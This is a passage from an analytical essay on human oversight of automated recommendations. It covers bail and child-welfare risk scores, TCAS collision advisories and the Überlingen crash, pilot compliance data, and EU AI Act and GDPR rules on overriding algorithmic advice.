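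The two studies may differ because of the form of the advice. A score of 7 out of 10 leaves the decision to the admissions officer, who has no instruction to defy or to use as an excuse. But the settings also differ, and a rejected student rarely makes the news, while a released defendant might.

Following recommendations more often does not always improve results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges had the same information before and after the election, so they probably followed more recommendations because they feared criticism.

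Even within the courts, the evidence conflicts on how much judges respond to risk scores. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little effect on their decisions. In Virginia, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. Judges there were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The public safety gains that the designers expected did not appear.

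### Knowing something that the software does not

Merchants did well with new products, and high-skill judges paid attention to mental health and drug use. In both cases, people seem to have helped because they had relevant information that the software lacked. Some of the best evidence for this comes from child-welfare hotlines, where Lee and colleagues describe a study in which the software sometimes displayed an incorrect risk score. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They presumably learned enough about the family from the call to see that something was wrong.

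Extra information is not enough, however. All the bail judges received the same kind of report, and most still did worse than the software. They also knew vivid but irrelevant details, such as another defendant's violent crime. For these judges, it might be better to build the useful facts into the software, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, than to rely on each judge to weigh them. This works only for consistently recorded facts.

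The evidence is mixed on whether discretion makes decisions fairer. In Allegheny County's child-welfare service, according to Lee and colleagues, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% when workers used their own judgement, compared with 20% under the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher terms when the defendant was Black, which widened the racial gap. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the software, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. The same policy on overrides could therefore improve fairness in one office and worsen it in another.

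The studies also disagree on whether frequent overriding is a sign of poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues cite research on hiring in which managers who often overrode the recommendations hired worse employees. Among the judges they studied, the frequency of overrides did not predict performance. An employer trying to identify people with poor judgement would do better to check how each person's overrides turned out than to count them.

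### Rationing overrides

An organisation could also limit the number of overrides. There is often a limit already, because a caseworker can't move a family into housing if no place is free. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a worker who can override a default rule K times over T periods. In each period, the worker sees how much an override would gain and decides whether to use one now or save it.

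The worker does best to override only when the gain is at least the expected value of saving that override for later. With two periods and one override left, that value is the worker's expected gain from overriding in the last period.

Suppose the default is right half the time, and an override gains 6 on average in the other half. The threshold is then 3. If the gains always lie between 5 and 7, the worker should override at the first opportunity. If nine in ten opportunities gain only 1 and the rest gain 51, the average and the threshold are the same, but the worker should pass up the small gains and wait for a large one.

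Pokharel and colleagues prove that the best rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not their size. If every gain doubles, so does the threshold for overriding, and the worker makes the same choices. A supervisor therefore can't conclude from a low override rate that discretion has little value. The worker may be saving overrides for rare cases where they matter a great deal.

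Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to an emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. As the model predicts, overrides were more common when people had recently moved out and freed places. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. These peaks would make sense if gains were fairly similar from case to case, but they note that staffing and intake schedules could also produce the pattern.

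The researchers inferred a default rule from past assignments and counted caseworkers' departures from it as overrides, so the caseworkers were not overriding an actual recommendation. Some of these departures may be cases that the inferred rule describes badly. The records also do not show whether the overrides helped the households.

The model assumes that workers know the gain from each override. Most of the bail judges evidently did not. A limit on overrides would have reduced the harm they could do, but they might have used their few overrides on the wrong defendants. It would also have restricted the judges whose overrides reduced misconduct.

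## Aircraft collision warnings: a limit replaced by an instruction

Pilots on a collision course may have only half a minute to act, whereas a bail judge can read a report before overriding a risk score. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II that tracks nearby aircraft and issues escape manoeuvres to the crew. Engineers wrote its logic as a large collection of rules, without machine learning, so its record is evidence about automated advice in general.

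### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the system in a 2011 booklet. TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance and altitude. It then estimates how long remains before the closest approach:

time left = distance / closing speed.

Two airliners 8.75 nautical miles apart and closing at 15 nautical miles a minute will reach each other in 35 seconds. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, that is the threshold for a resolution advisory, which recommends a vertical manoeuvre. The threshold is 15 seconds at the lowest altitudes where these advisories are issued. An earlier warning, "Traffic, traffic", only prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready.

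TCAS II first chooses a direction by projecting both flight paths and comparing a climb with a descent, favouring a manoeuvre that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the mildest advisory that still gives enough vertical separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude).

If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers coordinate by radio. The first computer to select "up" sends a message that restricts the other to "down". If both select the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher transponder address changes to the opposite direction.

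Corrective advisories require the crew to change vertical speed. Preventive advisories require no change and only use red on the display to mark the vertical speeds to avoid.

| Spoken advisory | Type | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Climb, climb" | Corrective | Climb, normally at 1,500 feet a minute |
| "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" (version 7.0) | Corrective | Slow the climb or descent to the limit on the display: 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute |
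| "Level off, level off" (version 7.1) | Corrective | Stop climbing or descending |
| "Monitor vertical speed" | Preventive | Stay out of the red band |

"Monitor vertical speed" is a rule recommendation because the crew may fly at any vertical speed outside the red band. "Climb" is a next-step recommendation.

The FAA expects pilots to follow an advisory at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control. They may decline if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft well enough to be sure of staying clear of it. A crew that declines takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. Pilots therefore have a duty to follow advisories, although the software does not enforce it.

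According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. It also causes a few.

### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

Version 7.0 introduced this announcement in the late 1990s. The previous version had used "Reduce climb, reduce climb" and "Reduce descent, reduce descent", which gave the direction of the change. The new words didn't give a direction, so pilots had to look at the display to find out what to do.

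The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, but some pilots increased it. *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), a bulletin from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, reports as many as 23 wrong responses in a year. It says the advisory was the only one whose spoken words did not make the required manoeuvre clear. The advisory was also the most common, at up to two-thirds of all resolution advisories. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported the errors among crews whose advisories appeared on a vertical speed display. Some other cockpits show the pitch angle to fly, which may be harder to misread.

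Pilots who responded correctly could also cause problems. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft 1,000 feet above that altitude. The advisory limits the climb to 500 feet a minute. A crew concentrating on holding exactly that rate may climb through its assigned altitude and trigger a "Climb" advisory in the aircraft above. EUROCONTROL found numerous such cases.

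Version 7.1 replaced the announcement with "Level off, level off" for all four limits. In the software this is still a limit, set at zero, but the crew hears an instruction to perform a manoeuvre that every pilot performs on every flight. EUROCONTROL's *“Level off, level off” RA* (2014) adds that the crew must stay level until the system announces "Clear of conflict" or issues another advisory.

The new instruction is often stricter than safety requires. A crew that could have kept climbing at 1,000 feet a minute now has to stop, sometimes hundreds of feet below its assigned altitude. The FAA acknowledges this and says the designers accepted it to make the advisory's meaning unmistakable. The FAA expected the change to modestly increase departures from assigned altitudes, while EUROCONTROL expected it to reduce them because crews would no longer drift through their assigned altitude.

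Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, tested version 7.1 on more than eight million simulated encounters based on recorded flights. Simulations can test whether levelling off keeps aircraft apart, but not whether a startled pilot understands the instruction.

Regulators then took several years to bring the change into cockpits.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | Approval of the technical standard for version 7.1 |
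| December 2011 | Publication of the European Union's mandate |
| 1 March 2012 | EU deadline for new aircraft |
| 1 January 2014 | Worldwide deadline for new installations, set by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO |
| 1 December 2015 | EU deadline for existing aircraft |
| 1 January 2017 | ICAO deadline for existing installations |

The EU mandate covers aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or can carry more than 19 passengers. In 2011 the FAA expected older versions to remain in use for the foreseeable future where regulators allowed them.

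The designers removed the pilot's choice of vertical speed and, at the same time, replaced words that gave no direction with words that did, so this history does not prove that instructions work better than limits. Going back to "Reduce climb" might have prevented many of the wrong responses while keeping the limit. The mistakes resemble those of people who read declarative models as sequences of steps. In both cases people had to work out an action from a condition, and pilots had only seconds to do it.

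Version 7.1 also kept the "Monitor vertical speed" advisory. A crew that changes nothing is already complying with it, so a misunderstanding is less likely to matter.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, and all 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

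| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 | "Descend, descend" | "Climb, climb", just as the crew starts to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent to the controller | |
| 8 | | "Increase climb" |

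The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, a spare copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from steepening. Then the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again.

The controller did not know about either advisory. He was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual warning of conflicts on his radar screen. He missed the Boeing's report because another aircraft called at the same time.

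The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU concludes that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, since the Boeing would then have stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended, which could also have separated the aircraft. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended.

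Even with an instruction as definite as "Climb", the crew needed to know which instruction took priority, and the rules on this were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described visual lookout and obeying controllers as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The BFU objects even to the word "recommendation" in German air traffic law, because it suggests that pilots have a choice. In its view, TCAS makes sense only if all crews worldwide comply with it.

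EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), already in preparation when the aircraft collided, describes earlier incidents in which crews responded inadequately to advisories. In one of them, a controller's instruction contradicted an advisory.

### Little time and little private information

The BFU accepts that pilots should have the final decision in principle, but says that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". On that view, the usual argument for discretion, that the person on the spot has information that the software lacks, does not apply.

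The Tupolev's crew, for example, had spent more than a minute discussing the other aircraft, and one of them said it was in sight. The controller then told them there was traffic to their right, but the Boeing was on their left. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them. A distant light at night gives little indication of altitude, and nobody on board could see which manoeuvre the Boeing's crew had been told to make.

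A crew's choice also affects the other aircraft. If two crews are each free to climb or descend, both can choose reasonably and their aircraft can still collide. Coordination removes this risk only if each crew can rely on the other to comply.

When a crew has only seconds to act, must coordinate with another crew and knows little that the warning system doesn't, a definite instruction is more reliable than advice that leaves the crew to choose. Few of these conditions hold for a doctor who is planning surgery over several days and has just examined the patient.

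Version 7.1 also detects when one crew is not responding correctly to an advisory and reverses the other crew's advisory. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory during an encounter, but sometimes failed to do so when the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. EUROCONTROL found up to seven such cases a year, including Überlingen and a near-collision in Japan in 2001. With version 7.1, the Boeing's crew at Überlingen could have received "Climb, climb NOW".

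### How often pilots comply

Pilots are required to comply with the advisories, but compliance has been far from complete. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to assess 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They assumed that all the aircraft had TCAS version 7.1.

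By a strict standard, pilots had followed 38% of the advisories after eight seconds. But a pilot who takes the expected five seconds to react may not be able to reach the required vertical speed in the remaining three. Under a second method that allows for this, compliance was 55%, and another 31% of responses were in the right direction but too weak. The table uses the second method and combines the researchers' figures for levelling off from climbs and descents.

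| Advisory | Cases | Followed | Too weak | No response | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0.1% |

Only one of the 759 "Level off" advisories led to a clear change in the wrong direction. That is encouraging, but nobody can calculate the improvement, because the 23 wrong responses a year to the old announcement came from an unknown total. The strict method classes more than 40% of responses to "Level off" as opposite, but Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it overcounts and recommend checking with data from the aircraft.

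"Climb" and "Descend" are just as definite as "Level off", but pilots followed them only half as often. One likely reason is that "Level off" usually comes when the crew is about to level off anyway. Crews followed "Climb" in 40% of cases when they were already climbing, 25% when they were descending and 9% when they were in level flight. The FAA had noticed years earlier that pilots ignored most advisories that reversed their vertical direction, so version 7.0 began many encounters with a limit instead. People evidently follow a clear instruction more often when it is close to what they already intend to do.

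Alert fatigue is unlikely to explain the poor compliance. The data contained 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years, so lack of practice seems a more plausible cause. The FAA says most failures to respond occur because the pilot can see the other aircraft, but Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see it. They did not investigate why.

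Pilots' compliance with the 144 "Monitor vertical speed" advisories could not be assessed, because the aircraft's radio messages do not include the limit. The data therefore can't show whether pilots follow today's limits more or less reliably than instructions.

Airbus promotes a function of the autopilot and flight director (the display that guides the pilot's steering) to help crews follow advisories accurately. The function addresses weak and late responses, which better wording alone may not fix.

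### ACAS X

A newer system, ACAS X, replaces the hand-written rules with a table that a computer has optimised in advance. Its designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process and calculate which advisory is best in each situation. The system also allows for uncertainty about where the aircraft are, whereas TCAS II uses a single estimate.

ICAO reports that in simulations, the version for airliners reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS II version 7.1. It also produced fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer reversals. ICAO accepts it as an alternative to version 7.1, and the two systems can coordinate.

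Pilots should notice little difference with ACAS X. ICAO says advisories are displayed the same way, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that the designers wanted pilots to receive identical advisories so that their existing training would still apply. So ACAS X presumably keeps "Monitor vertical speed", although neither organisation mentions preventive advisories specifically.

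## What human oversight requires of each kind of recommender

EUROCONTROL compared pilots' responses across many flights and discovered that pilots were misreading an advisory. No single crew could have made that comparison. Overseeing a recommender requires both this kind of review and people who can reject bad advice when it arrives. In the European Union, two laws shape that oversight: the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

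### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement, courts and access to essential services, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. A system can be high-risk even if it only gives advice. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose.

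The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider (usually the developer) to enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
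- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that they resist it. Its rules are stricter for software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

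The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

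There is still little official guidance on oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and explain only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on meeting the requirements will come later. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN published a draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment. It covers human oversight in more detail. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and has sections on testing for automation bias and on situations where a person cannot intervene in time.

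### When optional advice counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

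*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, takes "solely" to mean without meaningful human intervention. On that reading, leaving the final decision to a human would not exempt a system if that person signs off without looking at the case.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked to see the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

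The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it either. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on this factual finding.

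Advice described as optional may not count as optional in law. An organisation can't tell whether it does from the overall rate at which its decisions follow the advice. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 100 have low scores. It refuses 97 of those and, for other reasons, 300 of the 900 with good scores. The bank has followed the score in only about 70% of cases, but it has refused 97% of the applicants with low scores.

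The judgment gives no percentage for "almost all", and it concerned a score that one company passed to another. It is less clear how far the judgment applies to a bank's own software advising the bank's staff. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, advises organisations to presume that a system is automated if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as a practical precaution, not as an interpretation of the law.

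Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that a separate Commission proposal would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the GDPR and the first draft of the AI Act. He argues that people are bad at the kind of oversight these policies require.

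Some of the policies restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token human. Others let a human make the final decision, but people often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, in which people understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

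Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes when the agency adopted it because it predicts better than they do. In a 2016 case about a sentencing risk score, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any decisions.

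Green's second complaint is that a human overseer lets an organisation take credit for the algorithm when it works and blame a junior employee when it fails. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false face recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the companies and the chief were more responsible, because they had chosen to use it.

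Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

### Replies and newer evidence

Article 14 of the AI Act presents human oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. This is one reply to the charge that the law accepts a bad system as long as someone watches it, but its strength depends largely on how strictly regulators enforce those other requirements.

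Another reply is that someone who predicts worse than the software overall may still have information the software lacks. The better judges in the bail study seem to have used such information well, and Green himself mentions child-welfare staff who caught many of an algorithm's errors.

The form of the advice matters too. In the wildfire game (2025), players who could choose only from the AI's best moves did slightly better than the AI alone. This supports Green's view that agencies should test people and software together, but it is also evidence against his general pessimism about what people can add.

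Other recent results support Green's view. In the 2026 Kenyan trial, an expert panel found most of the clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending saw recommendations either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one without that feature. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

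The EDPS accepts much of the criticism but keeps oversight as one safeguard among several. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: the overseer needs a means of intervening, relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition was often unmet in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on benefits. Many employees processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

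The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also takes a position similar to Green's on bad systems. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, an organisation should not put it into use until the risks have been dealt with.

Green and the EDPS both warn about rubber-stamping, but override rates are a poor test for it. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if humans agree with the software too often. Suppose the software is right in 98% of cases. A perfect overseer would then agree with it 98% of the time, close to the 100% of someone who approves everything without looking. A minimum override rate of 5% would force the perfect overseer to reject some correct recommendations.

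Planting known errors is a better test of oversight. If supervisors insert 50 wrong recommendations into a training exercise, a careful overseer should catch most of them, while someone who approves everything will catch none. The EDPS checklist includes such exercises, provided they do not affect real people.

Green's argument is most convincing against policies that treat the mere presence of a human as a safeguard. It is weaker when the overseer has a specific task that a person can do. That task depends on the kind of advice.

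### Next steps: judging one action

The hip patient's doctor can't tell from the words "deliver the anaesthesia" whether the software's data included the chest infection. The screen should therefore list the main facts behind the recommendation so that she can look for what is missing, which is much easier than checking the software's calculations.

An explanation meant to persuade the human overseer could do harm. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices became less accurate when the software gave a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

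The doctor also needs a real alternative. A "reject" button may satisfy the wording of Article 14, but it leaves her to work out the next step on her own. The software could show the second-best action, or let her postpone the decision and state what she is waiting for.

A person reviewing a recommendation can choose an alternative in practice only if her employer lets her. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

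Green sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the advice. The doctor then has an alternative in mind when she reads the advice, and the hospital can measure how often the software changes her answer for the worse. Doing this for every decision would take too long, so a hospital might do it only for a random sample and the most serious cases.

A pilot with half a minute to act can't do any of this, so oversight has to happen mostly before and after the event, through training, clear exceptions and a review of how crews responded.

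### Option sets: seeing what the list leaves out

A list can look complete when it isn't. So its user needs to know what the software excluded and why, because the right response depends on the reason.

If the cut-off for the hip patient is an 87% chance of walking unaided, an operation with an 86.8% chance narrowly misses the list. The doctor might reasonably prefer that operation for a patient who is terrified of general anaesthesia. But if the option of waiting is missing because the software has no record of the infection, she should distrust the whole list.

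The software could show only the excluded options that just missed the list, since showing all of them would defeat the purpose of having a list. It could also let the doctor type in any other option to find out why it is absent. "Below the cut-off", "not available today" and "not in the model" would be useful answers.

A strict set that users can never go outside is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". The article requires this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, which may leave some room for strict sets. A hospital could keep most of the benefit of a strict set by letting a doctor go outside it only if a second doctor agrees.

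Suppose a bank's software gives a loan officer two options, "refuse" and "offer a smaller loan". The officer makes the final choice, but the software has already rejected the loan the customer asked for. Following the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a court might well treat that rejection as the decision.

Strict sets also need audits of ordinary cases, because they allow no overrides that an auditor could investigate. If the lists are supposed to contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, an auditor who checks 200 random cases should find about 10 failures. Finding 20 would be strong evidence that the lists have become less reliable. The auditor should get the correct diagnoses from later tests or from doctors who have not seen the lists, since the diagnosis on file could only have come from the list.

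### Rules: following a case over time

A doctor and the colleagues who take over from her can break a rule such as "surgery must eventually follow diagnosis" without rejecting any advice, just by doing nothing. The overseer therefore has to keep track of obligations, including those that nobody has acted on.

For each pending rule, the screen should show how long it has been pending, who is responsible for it and any deadline. A rule without a deadline needs a review date, or nobody may notice a delay. The software should stop listing rules that nobody can break any more, so they do not hide the ones that matter.

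Software should report a conflict between rules as soon as it arises. Suppose a hospital requires surgery within 36 hours of assessment and forbids anaesthesia during a course of amoxicillin. If a doctor prescribes a five-day course an hour after the assessment, the two rules conflict immediately. Software that monitors the rules together can warn her before the first dose, when she could still consider another antibiotic. If it checked each rule separately, it would report a problem only when the deadline passed.

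When two rules conflict, someone has to decide which one to follow. A designer can set priorities in advance for common conflicts, but for the rest the hospital should name a person with the authority to decide. Otherwise whoever is on duty has to choose, and will break a hospital rule either way.

When a case can no longer satisfy a rule, the screen should keep showing that the rule has failed. If the software silently drops the rule, as Donadello and colleagues' does, a doctor who joins the case later will not learn of an important failure. She needs to know whether it calls for a remedy, such as an extra test, or no longer matters.

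Overseers must also read the rules correctly, and Article 14 requires the system to make this possible. People tend to read rules as sequences of steps, so a hospital should test whether staff understand the rules before using them. It could show staff a rule and several possible next actions, then ask which ones the rule permits.

### Blocks: a fast way through

When the software blocks an action, the clinician using it may be unable to override it, so oversight falls to whoever can grant an exception. In the warfarin trial, that was a pharmacist reached by phone, and four patients waited too long for treatment. A process for granting exceptions needs someone on duty at all hours and a target response time.

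The software also needs a plan for when nobody answers a request. It could let the order through after a few minutes and flag it for urgent review, which makes sense if a delay is likely to be more dangerous than the order. If the order could kill the patient immediately, the request should go to a second person instead.

The hospital should then review how people use the route. If pharmacists approve 95 of 100 requests, the block is mostly delaying justified orders and should probably become a dismissible alert. A low approval rate is harder to interpret, because clinicians who expect a refusal may not ask. Reviewers should also sample abandoned orders and look for signs that staff entered false data to avoid the block.

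Turning off a system that blocks actions takes more thought than turning off one that only advises. Without the advice, a hospital's doctors go back to deciding on their own, but if the hospital turns off a block on dangerous drug combinations, orders that the block used to catch will go through. The "safe state" that Article 14 requires might then be the older practice of pharmacists checking orders and phoning the doctor.

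### Records that show what discretion costs

The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Some outcomes take longer than that to appear. A hospital that wants to know whether hip patients can walk unaided after a year, for example, has to keep the relevant records beyond the six-month minimum, within the GDPR's limits on storing personal data.

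Automatic logs may also leave out what the person did and why. Two draft CEN standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) and *prEN 18229-1*, cover logging in AI systems. To measure what is lost through discretion, an organisation needs at least the following.

| Record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Advice given | The exact advice, the time, the software version and the action the software ranked highest, even if the user did not see it |
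| Options open | What the user could select, what the software excluded and why, and whether an exception route was available |
| Action taken | What the user did and when, including delays and abandoned orders |
| Reason | A short explanation, with any facts the software lacked |
| Outcome | The same measure at the same interval for every case, whether or not the user followed the advice |

The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing every override and also sampling other decisions, such as 10% of the logs. Asking for reasons only when people override would make agreement the easier choice and leave the organisation without knowing why people accepted bad advice. Asking a brief question after a random sample of accepted recommendations would help with both problems.

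The cost of discretion for a next-step recommender is

share of cases overridden × (average result the advice would have achieved in those cases − average result people achieved in them).

Suppose staff override the advice for 180 of 1,000 patients, and 70% of those 180 recover. If 75% would have recovered under the advice, the overrides led to nine fewer recoveries, lowering the overall recovery rate by 0.9 percentage points. If 60% would have recovered under the advice, the overrides led to 18 more recoveries.

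The records contain the 70% but not the 75% or the 60%, which is the same selection problem as in the bail study. An organisation can get a better estimate by having experts review overridden cases without knowing what the staff chose or what happened. If it is safe, an even better method is to make the advice binding in some randomly chosen places and optional in others, then compare results for all patients.

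When a recommender offers a set of options, people can lose value by choosing an action outside the set or by picking a worse option within it. These losses need separate calculations, so the record should include the top-ranked action. If the software also recorded the next step it would have recommended when it gave people only a rule, researchers could see how often those people chose differently and how those cases ended.

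Managers should be careful about reporting override figures for individual staff. Reporting them can make staff follow advice more often, as it may have done at Penda, which helps when the advice is good. But staff who know that managers count their overrides may also stop overriding bad advice.

### Who is responsible for an open choice

Even when advice leaves the choice to a person, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place the duties of oversight on the provider and the deployer. Article 14 sets requirements for the system, which the provider has to build, and Article 26 requires the deployer to find competent overseers and give them authority. Neither article places a duty on the individual overseer, although professional rules or an employment contract may do so.

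A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could know and change. If a doctor picks a poor option from a list despite knowing a reason against it, the mistake is largely hers. If the right option was missing and she had no practical way to find out, the people who designed the list or chose to make it strict are responsible. If she saw the problem but her manager had banned overrides, the manager is responsible.

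Rules make it harder to tell who is responsible. If several doctors see a patient and none arranges the surgery, each can say that the rule left the timing open, and blaming the last one on duty would be arbitrary. A hospital can prevent this by assigning each pending rule to a named person and explicitly handing it over at every shift change.

When a system blocks an action, the person who refuses an exception shares responsibility for the result, as does whoever decided how many pharmacists would work at night.

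The label "advisory" also should not decide by itself whether the software's maker is responsible. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions, but the Court still applied Article 22 to the score. The judgment concerns data protection and does not determine who pays compensation for a bad decision. More generally, though, a company that knows almost everyone follows its advice can hardly disclaim responsibility for the consequences because others made the final choice.

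The EDPS checklist calls for a review of a failure's underlying causes rather than a search for a scapegoat. The review may clear the overseer or find her at fault. To judge her fairly, reviewers need to know which options were on her screen at the time, and few organisations could reconstruct that unless they had recorded it.
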